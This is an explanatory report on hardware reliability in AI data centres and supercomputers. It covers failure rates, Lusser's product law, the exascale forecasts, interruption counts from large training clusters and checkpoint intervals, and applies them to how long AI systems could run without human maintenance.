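# Component count and reliability limits for autonomous AI systems without human maintenance

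## What failure, repair and running without people mean

Today's AI systems run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of computers and the power lines, cooling plant and cables that serve them. People work in these buildings every day, and a good part of their work is repair. Reliability engineering, the study of how long things work and why they stop, offers a way to find out what would stop an AI system first, and when, if nobody maintained the machines it runs on.

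Time to failure depends a good deal on whether it is measured for a whole job or a single chip. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of a new type of accelerator, a processor specialised for AI computation. In the cluster's early days, the median time between failures for a training job on more than 1,440 accelerators was as low as 2.67 hours. One faulty machine was enough to halt the job while nearly all the others still worked. Because a job can stop within hours on chips that last for years, job failures and chip failures need separate terms.

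### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the usual terms. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what engineers judge to be the cause.

Suppose that one memory cell in an accelerator has a manufacturing flaw and sometimes loses the bit it should hold. The flaw is a fault. It does no harm while no program uses the cell, and during that time it is called dormant. Heavy use can activate it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators), notes that training language models can activate hidden defects that would probably have passed the factory's stress tests. If the training program stores a number in the cell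 and the bit flips, the wrong number is an error. The error may still do no harm, because the program may overwrite the number before reading it. But if the program reads the number and the hardware detects a mistake it cannot correct, the process shuts down and the machine fails, meaning that it stops delivering its share of the computation.

The same chain repeats at the level of the cluster, where the machine's failure is a fault. Because the machines compute in step, that fault can halt the whole training run.

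Operators can now restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the computation's state. This clears the error but not the fault, which can cause the same error again until somebody replaces the chip or stops the software from using the bad cell. An interruption, meaning any event that stops a job, therefore does not necessarily mean that a part has been lost. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a fast way to resume training after hardware faults, cites a measurement across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where a restart on the same hardware cured 22.7% of failures, and a study with 256 GPUs, where restarting the processes could cure 73%. Because these shares differ so much, the number of dead parts can't be inferred from the number of interruptions. Counting the machines that operators take out of service works little better. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU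 cluster, points out that operators remove machines for slow performance and as a precaution, as well as for confirmed hardware failures.

### How often, and for how long

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of time for a component that still works. When λ is constant, the mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1/λ. For example, *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI infrastructure. If those percentages refer to machines and the rate is constant, the MTTF is between 20 months (1/0.05) and 50 months (1/0.02).

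The mean time to failure (MTTF) is an average that is easy to misread as a lifespan. If the failure rate λ is constant, the share of components still working after time *t* is e^(−λt). When *t* equals the MTTF, that share is e^(−1), or about 37%, so nearly two thirds of the components have failed.

Availability is the fraction of time for which a machine is ready to work, and it brings in repair:

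availability = MTTF / (MTTF + repair time)

Returning a machine to service faster raises its availability even if it fails just as often. On the cluster in *SIGMA*, a faulty machine at first took 116.36 hours to return to service. After Microsoft automated the process of diagnosing machines, handing them over for repair and validating them, the time fell to 11.87 hours. If a machine runs for an average of 1,000 hours (about six weeks) between failures, its availability is 1,000 / 1,116.36, or 89.6%, with the longer time and 1,000 / 1,011.87, or 98.8%, with the shorter one.

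If nobody repairs a machine, its repair time is infinite and its long-run availability is zero, however good the machine is. It is then more useful to ask how many machines still work after a given time. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, likewise distinguishes repairable systems, which return to satisfactory operation after a failure, from non-repairable populations, whose members fail one by one until none remain. A fleet of computers without technicians becomes a non-repairable population unless something else repairs it.

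### The three phases of a component's life

Treating λ as constant is also a simplification. Engineers have found that failure rate plotted against age follows a bathtub-shaped curve for a wide range of mechanical and electronic products.

The failure rate starts high and drops quickly. This period of early failures, caused by weak parts and bad assembly, typically lasts from several weeks to a few months, according to NIST. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the language model OLMo 2, gives an example. Both of the team's clusters needed an initial testing period, in which the team found problems such as ill-seated cables and a wrong ordering of the machines in the communication software. The paper describes the hardware vendors' help as indispensable. After that period, the two clusters were about equally reliable.

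The failure rate λ then stays constant for a long period, in which most systems spend most of their lives and MTTF = 1/λ holds. Finally, the rate rises again as materials age, which is called wear-out.

Memory chip failure rates in the flat middle of the curve are measured in parts per million per thousand hours. At ten parts per million, λ is one in a hundred million per hour and the MTTF is more than 11,000 years. No one expects a chip to last that long, because the MTTF reflects only how rarely chips fail during the flat period and doesn't indicate when that period ends. When it ends matters a great deal for unattended machines, but is harder to determine. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes that manufacturers rarely have enough early and late failure data to calibrate the whole curve for a product, so they estimate it from models.

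When the system fails depends partly on how old the hardware is when people leave. A cluster in its first month would lose machines faster than the same cluster a year later, and in either case the hardware would eventually wear out.

### What human maintenance consists of

Restarts are the simplest remedy, and software can trigger many of them without human help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer with thousands of GPUs in several clusters, describes responses that escalate from a software reboot to a power cycle (switching the machine off and on) and finally to handing the machine to its vendor. A repaired machine must pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours under heavy load before it rejoins the fleet.

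When a restart does not help, a person or software has to find the faulty part. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline for tests that last many hours. Each machine contains more than 100 parts that a technician can replace on site, and the symptoms can be misleading. In one pattern, faulty memory modules caused both memory errors and slow data connections. Google now uses an AI model for most of the diagnosis, giving it the test results and a map of the machine's parts. In a live trial, automatic diagnosis covered 93.9% of cases on machines with Nvidia's H100 GPU and 82.8% on machines with one of Google's TPU accelerators. Expert technicians take the cases that remain unsolved after repeated attempts.

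The diagnosis, however, produces an instruction for a technician. If the suspect part is a CPU, the technician first removes and reinserts it. If the machine fails its tests again, the technician replaces the CPU, and after that the motherboard. The machine goes back to testing after each attempt. At Google, waiting for a technician takes even longer than the tests.

Replacing hardware does not fix a software defect. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta's engineers traced a growing number of storage-drive failures to a fatal bug in the drives' firmware, the software built into the device. A replacement drive with the same firmware would have the same bug, so somebody has to write, test and install a patch. Diagnosing a defect can also take longer than the training time it wastes. The *SIGMA* team spent four days diagnosing a numerical bug in one routine,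 although the bug had wasted less than an hour of training.

All of this assumes a working building. Avižienis and colleagues count power sources and cooling air as part of a computer's environment, which is outside the system but necessary to it. People run and repair the power stations, the grid and the cooling plant. People also order, make and deliver the spare parts, and a well-stocked storeroom only delays the need for deliveries.

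### Three ways of running without people

"Without people" can mean at least three things, and the maintenance that remains differs in each.

Unattended software is AI that runs without human operators on hardware that people still maintain. An example would be a program that rented computers from a cloud company and managed its own operation. The company's technicians would keep replacing parts and the power would stay on, whether or not anyone there knew what the program was doing. The program would have to handle its own restarts and fix its own bugs.

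Unattended hardware means machines that nobody repairs or resupplies while they run. Avižienis and colleagues give the hardware of a deep-space probe as an example of what they call a closed system, one from which nobody can practically remove faults. Engineers can still send the probe new software, which counts as maintenance under the paper's definition, but they can't send a new circuit board. Unlike a probe with its own power source, an unattended data centre would also stop when the public grid stopped, even if its chips still worked.

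Self-sufficient AI is much more demanding. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed it in January 2026 as a milestone for forecasters. She means a set of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The system would still be fully maintained, but by robots instead of people, and they would have to keep up the power supply and the buildings and eventually mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips.

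| Kind of maintenance | Unattended software | Unattended hardware | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | By the AI itself | Automatic, or by remote command | By the AI itself |
| Diagnosis | People for the hardware, the AI for its own software | Automatic or remote | By the AI |
| Part swaps | By people | None | By robots |
| Software patches | By the AI for its own software | Automatic or remote, if at all | By the AI |
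| Power, cooling and spares | From people | Only what lasts without attention | From plants and factories that AI runs |

Real situations may fall between the columns. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss an AI that makes all the decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Such an AI would need no human expertise but would still depend on people for physical work. Lee's examples of this work include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them.

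### The claim in three premises

Some writers argue from the need for all this upkeep that an AI could not outlast the people who maintain it. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. An AI needs very many components.
2. Many of those components fail often.
3. Only people can repair them.

The argument appeals to people because large clusters have many parts and stop often. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 GPUs. Wen and colleagues give eight GPUs and 100 replaceable parts per machine as typical, which would mean about 200,000 parts in total. A training job that needs all its machines at once stops more often than any one of them does. Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* attributes 78% of them to hardware. That rate equals one interruption per server about every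 435 days, so interruptions were frequent mainly because the job used so many servers. Some of them will have needed only a restart.

In the availability formula, the number of components and their failure rates lower the whole system's MTTF, and the repair time becomes infinite once people are gone because only they can make repairs. The argument needs both points because a system that fails every few hours can still be available most of the time if repair is quick, and one that nobody can repair may still run for years if it seldom fails.

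The premise about repair also matters more in some cases than in others. For unattended software, it concerns only bugs and restarts, because technicians still replace the parts. For unattended hardware, by definition nothing repairs the parts, so the system runs only as long as its machines last. Self-sufficient AI is the case that the premise rules out. The definitions do not settle whether the premise is true. Avižienis and colleagues require an external agent for maintenance, but their list of possible maintainers includes "humans or other systems". They add that repair can count as a form of fault tolerance if the system's boundary includes whoever does the repairing. In a self-sufficient AI, the robots would be inside that boundary.

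## Why more components mean more failures

The argument that an AI could not outlast the people who maintain it begins with the number of components. If a system needs all its parts, each added part gives it one more way to fail. Engineers calculate the effect with Lusser's law, named after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who helped design the V-1 flying bomb and worked on American missiles in the 1950s.

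### Lusser's product law

A series system works only while every one of its components works. Let r₁ be the probability that the first component survives a given period, r₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to r_N. If the components fail independently, so that one failure does not change the chances of another, the probability R that all of them survive is the product:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N

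When all N components have the same reliability r, this becomes R = r^N, a form that Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out.

If a system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, which is lower than either. With many parts, the product falls quickly even if each part is very good. If each part has a 99% chance of surviving a year, a system of 100 parts has a 0.99^100 chance, or 37%, of getting through the year without a failure. With 1,000 parts, the chance is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000.

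If the failure rate λ is constant, each component survives to time *t* with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying N of these together gives e^(−Nλt), which is the survival curve of a single component with the failure rate Nλ. So:

system failure rate = Nλ

system MTTF = 1/(Nλ) = component MTTF / N

(If the components differ, their failure rates simply add up.)

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimated how soon a network link would fail in a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with its own link. They assumed that each link has a mean time to failure of five years, or 43,800 hours. Dividing by 100,000 gives 0.438 hours, so the first link failure would come after about 26 minutes on average, and half the time within about 18 minutes.

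A system with fewer parts can run much longer before its first failure. Patel and Nishball also considered a network module that merges the links in pairs, leaving 50,000. They estimated that a merged link would last only four years on average, but the first failure would come after 42 minutes instead of 26.

The five-year MTTF is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one, although *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) still cites the resulting estimate of less than half an hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for the job Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs after Llama 3. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would stop about every 50 minutes from all causes, not just broken links.

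### When the assumptions fail

Lusser's law holds for a series system whose components fail independently. Dividing the MTTF by N also requires a constant failure rate. Real clusters depart from all of these conditions, and some departures make the estimated reliability too high while others make it too low.

A cluster is a series system only for a job that needs all of it. In the example above, the first link fails after 26 minutes, which would stop a job that needs every link. But after a year without repair, e^(−0.2) of the links, or 82%, still work, so most small jobs that need only a few links each could carry on. In his talk *Checkpointing Tips*, Atchley (2023) told users of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that a job on 20% of the machine would run five times as long between failures as a job on the whole machine.

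Whether a job needs every machine also depends on the software. Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, note that some AI training jobs can lose a machine and give up only its contribution to one step. A climate simulation that loses a machine loses the part of the planet that machine was simulating, and has to go back to its last checkpoint.

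Lusser's law multiplies the reliabilities of the parts, which is valid only if they fail independently. Take the 1,000 parts with 99% yearly reliability again, and suppose that they fail only when a shared power feed fails, which happens in one year out of 100. The average number of part failures is still ten a year. But the parts now all fail together, so the series system has a 99% chance of surviving the year instead of 0.004%. Lusser's law is therefore too pessimistic about a series system whose parts share a cause of failure. Assuming independence is too optimistic for a system that relies on spares, because the same event disables the spares too.

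Failures in real machines are often linked. In slides on failure records from several supercomputers, Tiwari reports that failures cluster in time and space. One failure can also cause others. *Toward Exascale Resilience* (Cappello, Geist and colleagues, 2014) describes a supercomputer in which a single broken fan caused several hardware components to stop working. The resulting flood of error messages overwhelmed the monitoring network and crashed the monitoring system, which brought down the entire machine.

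A system's failure rate changes over time. Schroeder and Gibson, in *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems*, examined 23,000 failures that Los Alamos National Laboratory had recorded over nine years on more than 20 systems. They found that a new failure was most likely soon after the previous one and grew less likely with time. If the rate were constant, the time since the last failure would make no difference. Over a longer period, a machine can become much more reliable with roughly the same number of parts. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) cites a report that the average time between failures on the supercomputer ASCI White rose from 5 hours in January 2001 to 40 hours in February 2003.

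Wear-out can greatly change a system's MTTF even when the average component life stays the same. Suppose that the links in Patel and Nishball's cluster still last five years on average, but that each link's failure rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to its age. The probability that one link survives to age t is then e^(−(t/a)²), where *a* is about 5.6 years. The product law still applies at every age, so the probability that all N links survive is e^(−N(t/a)²). The system's MTTF is therefore the component's MTTF divided by the square root of N, or about 316. The first failure comes after nearly six days on average, compared with 26 minutes with a constant failure rate.

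| Share of links still working without repair | Constant failure rate | Rate rising with age |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 82% | 97% |
| After 5 years | 37% | 46% |
| After 10 years | 14% | 4% |

Links in both columns have the same average life. An unattended cluster with the second kind of link would do better for years and then lose nearly everything. Part count and MTTF are therefore not enough to distinguish the two clusters.

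### From vacuum tubes to integrated circuits

Lusser's law fits missiles well because most of their parts have to work and nobody can repair one in flight. Early electronic computers had the same problem on a larger scale, but people could repair them.

ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, had roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes. A vacuum tube is a glass device that switches or amplifies current using a heated filament, and it burns out like a light bulb. If the tubes had lasted 3,000 hours on average, one would have failed every ten minutes, and the machine would have been almost useless. The engineers therefore ran the tubes well below their rated voltage and power, a practice called derating, which slows the damage from heat and current.

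Cappello and colleagues give ENIAC's MTTF as two days. If tubes caused all of its failures, multiplying 48 hours by its 18,000 tubes gives an MTTF of 864,000 hours, or about 99 years, per tube. About 1% of the tubes therefore failed each year, the same rate as in the first worked example above. No tube would have lasted 99 years. The operators replaced each one as it failed, which helped keep ENIAC usable.

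Transistors, which replaced vacuum tubes during the 1950s, were smaller, cooler and more reliable. But engineers responded by designing circuits with many more of them, and workers still had to solder each one to its neighbours by hand, which made every joint another component in series. In 1958 Jack Morton, a vice-president of Bell Labs, wrote of a "tyranny of numbers", in which engineers knew in principle how to build much more capable machines, but those machines would need too many separate parts to be affordable or reliable.

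Engineers solved this problem by making the parts together. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments in 1958 and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959 developed the integrated circuit, which holds many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. A factory makes the whole circuit in one process and tests it as a unit, and a few dozen pins replace thousands of soldered joints.

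The tyranny of numbers was a sound application of Lusser's law, but the forecast was wrong because engineers changed both N and λ. A machine that is already running when its maintainers leave has to keep the parts it has, so derating is the only one of these remedies that software could still apply, by running the chips more slowly.

### What to count

Integrated circuits also make it hard to say how many components a computer has. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors. If the chip is treated as a series system and fails at a rate of 5% a year, each transistor has a failure rate of about 2.4 in ten trillion per year. If the transistors failed as often as ENIAC's tubes, the chip would have 66 failures every second.

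The per-transistor failure rate can only be obtained by dividing a chip's measured failure rate by its number of transistors. It would help predict the failure rate of other chips if a chip with twice as many transistors failed twice as often. That isn't the case, because transistors on a chip share a manufacturing process and a factory test that rejects most of the bad chips, and designers use some of the transistors to detect and correct errors. Cappello and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% more circuitry could cancel the expected rise in errors from smaller transistors.

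GPU memory is a good example. It needs at least one transistor per bit, so the 80 gigabytes attached to an H100 contain at least 640 billion, about eight times as many as the processor chip itself. *Story of Two GPUs*, a study of two and a half years of critical errors on Nvidia's A100 and H100, nevertheless found that the memory ran more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware (*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) calls this contrary to common belief). Transistor numbers may still matter somewhat. Graziani and colleagues expect future machines to fail more often per node, partly because each node will have more transistors. (A node is one computer in the cluster.)

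Larger units raise the same problem in a milder form. Atchley illustrated Lusser's law with a machine of a million parts, each of which runs a million hours between failures, so that the machine fails every hour. He added that Frontier has more than 60 million parts. At a million hours per part, Frontier would fail every minute. In fact, Graziani and colleagues estimate its failure rate at 2 per 100,000 node-hours, which for all 9,408 nodes means one failure every 5.3 hours. One can divide the same failures among different units:

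| Unit | Number in Frontier | Implied MTTF per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Node | 9,408 | 5.7 years |
| GPU | 37,632 | 23 years |
| Part, by Atchley's count | 60 million | 36,000 years |

All three rows describe the same machine and give the same 5.3 hours, provided that the count and the MTTF come from the same row. Someone who multiplies the number of parts by the failure rate of a node will wrongly conclude that Frontier can't work at all. Arguments based on the size of AI systems can contain this mistake whenever they count transistors or parts without a failure rate for that same unit.

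The most practical unit to count is the part that a technician can replace, such as a memory module or a power supply. Operators record failures at this level, and a fault inside a part usually matters only if it stops the part from working. The connectors and links between parts need their own entries because they fail too, as in the 100,000-link example.

Engineers use a parts-count prediction to estimate a machine's failure rate before it is built. They list every part, look up a failure rate for each type in a handbook, and add up the rates. In the more detailed parts-stress version, they first adjust each rate for temperature and for how close the part runs to its rated limits, so running parts further below those limits, called derating, lowers the predicted failure rate. Other multipliers account for part quality and the environment, such as a quiet building or an aircraft.

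Predictions from different handbooks often differ by more than a factor of two for the same design. The US Department of Defense, British Telecom and others have each published a handbook with its own base rates and multipliers for the same kinds of part. Because the multipliers compound, small differences between them can produce large differences in the result. All the handbooks also treat failures as random events that occur at a constant rate. The sum they produce is the rate at which parts fail, which equals the rate at which the system fails only if it is a series system. For an unattended data centre, such a prediction could be off by a factor of two even before accounting for wear-out.

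### The exascale forecasts

Supercomputers offer a fairly clean test of forecasts based on component count. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked a working group whether a computer could reach exascale, a quintillion operations per second, by about 2015. The group's 2008 report listed resilience as one of four main obstacles. According to *Frontier* (2023), a paper on Frontier's architecture, the group projected that hardware would interrupt the machine every 24 minutes, or every four hours if parts became ten times as reliable.

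HPCwire's *The Other Exascale Challenge* (2010) quotes a 2009 white paper's prediction that, before 2015, saving a checkpoint and restarting might take longer than the average time between interruptions. A machine in that state would make no progress. Cappello and colleagues cited a prediction that large jobs on exascale machines could fail every 30 minutes. They reasoned that because processor clock speeds had stopped rising, a machine 1,000 times as powerful would need at least 1,000 times as many components and, other things being equal, would fail 1,000 times as often.

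Frontier became the first exascale machine in 2022. That October, insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022) quoted its programme director as saying that the time between failures on a system this size "is hours, it's not days". *Frontier* describes the machine's resilience as not much better than the four-hour projection. The later estimate of 5.3 hours by Graziani and colleagues is 13 times the 24 minutes in the basic forecast. The estimate is slightly too high because jobs occasionally stop without a node failing.

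The pessimistic forecasts were wrong by about a factor of ten, while the DARPA group's conditional forecast of four hours was close. One reason for the error is that the number of parts grew less than expected. Frontier gets most of its speed from GPUs in a modest number of large nodes, and it has much less memory and storage than the DARPA group wanted because these cost too much. Since Frontier had fewer parts to fail, its result does not mean that parts became ten times as reliable. Memory and power supplies were leading causes of interruptions, as the group had predicted.

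Interruptions also wasted less computing time than people had feared. In 2009 a checkpoint often took 15 to 30 minutes. Based on the figures Graziani and colleagues use, all of Frontier's nodes can save their checkpoints in about five minutes, far less than the time between failures. They modelled a year of Frontier's actual mix of jobs, most of which did not use the whole machine, and calculated that 95.7% of the computing time would go to useful work if every job saved checkpoints at the best interval, and 91.4% if no job saved any while running.

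Aurora, the exascale supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, fails at rates similar to those of large AI training clusters, according to *Aurora* (2025). Its operators rely on an automated system that monitors for failures and makes some repairs in place.

For a machine without technicians, the rate of permanent node failures matters more than the overall failure rate. Frontier has about 32 node failures a week, or one every 5.3 hours. Graziani and colleagues ignore the effect of nodes that need a manual reset or replacement, because it would be small even if this happened to a few nodes a week. If it happened to three a week and nobody came to fix them, Frontier would lose 156 nodes in a year, or 1.7% of the total, but a job that needed every node could not run after the first week. The figure of three is only an illustration, and the example assumes that the power, cooling, network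 and shared storage all keep working.

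## How often large AI clusters fail and how training continues

Most jobs on Frontier use only part of the machine, so a failed node usually stops only a fraction of the machine's work. Companies that train large language models often run one job on tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and the job needs all of them at once. Such a job is close to the series system that Lusser's law describes. Several operators have published how often their jobs stopped.

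### Why one faulty GPU stops the whole job

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates gradients, which indicate how much each parameter should change. The GPUs then add up their gradients over the network and all make the same change to the parameters. Engineers call this synchronous training, because no GPU can start step 101 until every GPU has finished step 100. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers divide them among many GPUs, which also have to wait for each other's results within each step.

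If one GPU stops, the others soon run out of work. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance training job in which one GPU became defective. Almost at once, every GPU in the job got stuck on network communication, and no machine reported an error. The job failed ten minutes later, when the communication software timed out, and left no evidence of which machine was at fault. Engineers ran various tests but reproduced the problem only after training GPT-2, a small and old language model, on several machines for more than six hours.

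A GPU that slows down without failing also delays the other GPUs in the job. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs suffered from slow machines and took 35% longer on average. Ferrero and colleagues cite a measurement that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Interruption counts miss most of this lost time because the job never stops. The lost time comes not only from faulty hardware, since a second study cited in *From Detection to Recovery* attributed most slowdowns to an uneven division of work among the GPUs and to pauses in which the software frees memory.

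### What operators have counted

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware, and 419 were unexpected, an average of one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours.

Later papers sometimes quote a different figure for the same job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but that is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and those caused by software. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to about one hardware interruption every four hours. Most of the planned interruptions would also disappear if nobody maintained the cluster. *TrainMover* (2024), which proposes a way to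 keep training through interruptions, lists driver updates, urgent security patches and the reassignment of servers among their causes.

Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions, according to the table of causes in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. At the paper's average rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job of that size would reach 678 in about ten weeks.

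| Cause of interruption | Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Memory attached to the GPU | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
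| Timeout in communication software | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Corrupted or invalid numbers | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Storage drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Operating system fault or reboot | Not listed | 77 (11%) |
| Other | 62 (15%) | 20 (3%) |

(The Llama 3 paper gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The same slip lowers its total for all GPU problems, which should be 64% instead of 58.7%.)

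Interruptions fell overall from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. Those from faulty GPUs fell from about 1.3 to 0.17, which Meta's engineers credit to their work on specific kinds of failure and their quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Those from GPU memory fell only from 0.65 to 0.53, which made memory the leading cause. PCIe devices had caused almost no interruptions before but now caused nearly a fifth of them, partly because of the bug in the drives' firmware. Operators can remove much of one cause within a hardware generation, but new causes then offset part of the gain.

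*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of records from two Meta clusters that run many different jobs. RSC-1 has about 16,000 A100 GPUs and RSC-2 has about 8,000. The paper calculates failure rates from jobs on more than 128 GPUs, counting a failure when a node went down or when a job crashed within minutes of a serious hardware alarm. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 nodes per day and RSC-2 had 2.34, although both clusters have the same design. RSC-1's rate may be higher because its jobs strain the GPUs more. Technicians also swapped GPUs about three times as often in RSC-1 as in RSC-2.

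RSC-1's 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 nodes per day. A driver bug caused most failures in late 2023, and a few nodes with bad network links raised the rate again in the summer of 2024. Some increases only reflected better detection, because a new automatic check exposed problems that had probably existed before. One cluster's failure rate over one period is therefore a weak basis for predicting another cluster's rate.

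Kokolis and colleagues also give an MTTF of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which *TrainMover* repeats, but this conflicts with their other figures. They project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs, which implies about 29 hours for 1,024, and they put jobs on 4,000 GPUs at around 10 hours.

The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* uses Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. It had 17 recorded failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty links between GPUs in the same server were the most common identified cause, with five cases. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8, assuming failures are independent.

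Microsoft's cluster of new accelerators had disruptions much more often at first. *SIGMA* reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on more than 1,600 accelerators. At that rate, 1,000 typical servers, which contain 8,000 accelerators, would have up to 28 disruptions a day.

According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), ByteDance reported 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in its systems over three months. An explicit failure comes with an error message or a machine that is clearly broken. In an implicit failure, the job hangs, slows down or produces strange results with no indication of why. About one failure in seven was implicit. The counts don't give a rate that can be compared with other clusters because the number of machines is missing. ByteDance also reports that a single job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training, but nothing indicates that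 the counts come from that job.

### Eighteen, thirty or fifty minutes

The other clusters can be compared by scaling their failure rates to 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. This assumes that the rate per server stays the same as the cluster grows.

| Cluster | Events counted | Events per 1,000 servers per day | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, later job on about 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
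| Meta RSC-2 | Hardware-related failures of large jobs | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| 504 B200 GPUs | Failures, including slowdowns | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Meta RSC-1 | Hardware-related failures of large jobs | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Microsoft, new accelerators | System disruptions | Up to 28 | 4 minutes |

The operators count different events, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful. Microsoft's row also covers the first months of an unfamiliar machine. By July 2025, a few months after the cluster went into service, jobs on 2,048 of its accelerators had run for more than 79 hours without interruption.

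*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* gives an interval of 18 minutes between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs, but its measured rate on 32,000 GPUs implies 50 minutes. The shorter interval requires about 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the measured 2.3. The paper describes the 18 minutes as an estimate from Meta's studies in one place and as production data in another. It does not derive the figure or explain why the two intervals differ.

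At RSC-1's rate of 6.50, the 98,304 GPUs that Meta used for its largest test would have a failure almost exactly every 18 minutes. But the paper doesn't connect its estimate to RSC-1, so the match may be a coincidence. A new cluster might also fail more often in its first months, or the links between buildings might add failures that a smaller cluster doesn't have, though the paper offers neither explanation. The interval matters a good deal to the paper's case, because a job that takes ten minutes to restart loses far more of its time when failures come every 18 minutes than when they come every 50.

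### How often to save a checkpoint

After an interruption, operators usually restart the whole training job from its last checkpoint. The job then repeats the work it did since that checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes time away from training.

Let C be the time a save takes, M the mean time to failure and τ the time between saves. Saving takes up a share C/τ of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and so destroys τ/2 of work. Since this happens once in every M, the share of time lost is τ/(2M). Together:

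overhead = C/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

τ = √(2 × C × M)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval, after the two researchers who derived it. If a save takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as in the Llama 3 job, the best interval is √372, or 19.3 minutes. If failures come every 18 minutes, it is √36, or 6 minutes.

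| | Failure every 186 minutes | Failure every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between saves | 19.3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time spent saving | 5.2% | 16.7% |
| Time spent on work that is lost | 5.2% | 16.7% |
| Total overhead | 10.4% | 33.3% |

Ten times as many failures therefore cause only about three times the overhead, because the job saves more often when failures are more frequent. The formula is approximate and works best when the losses are small compared with the time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues tested a similar formula, which also includes restart time, against records of real jobs that had trained for at least 48 hours, and its predictions agreed fairly well with them.

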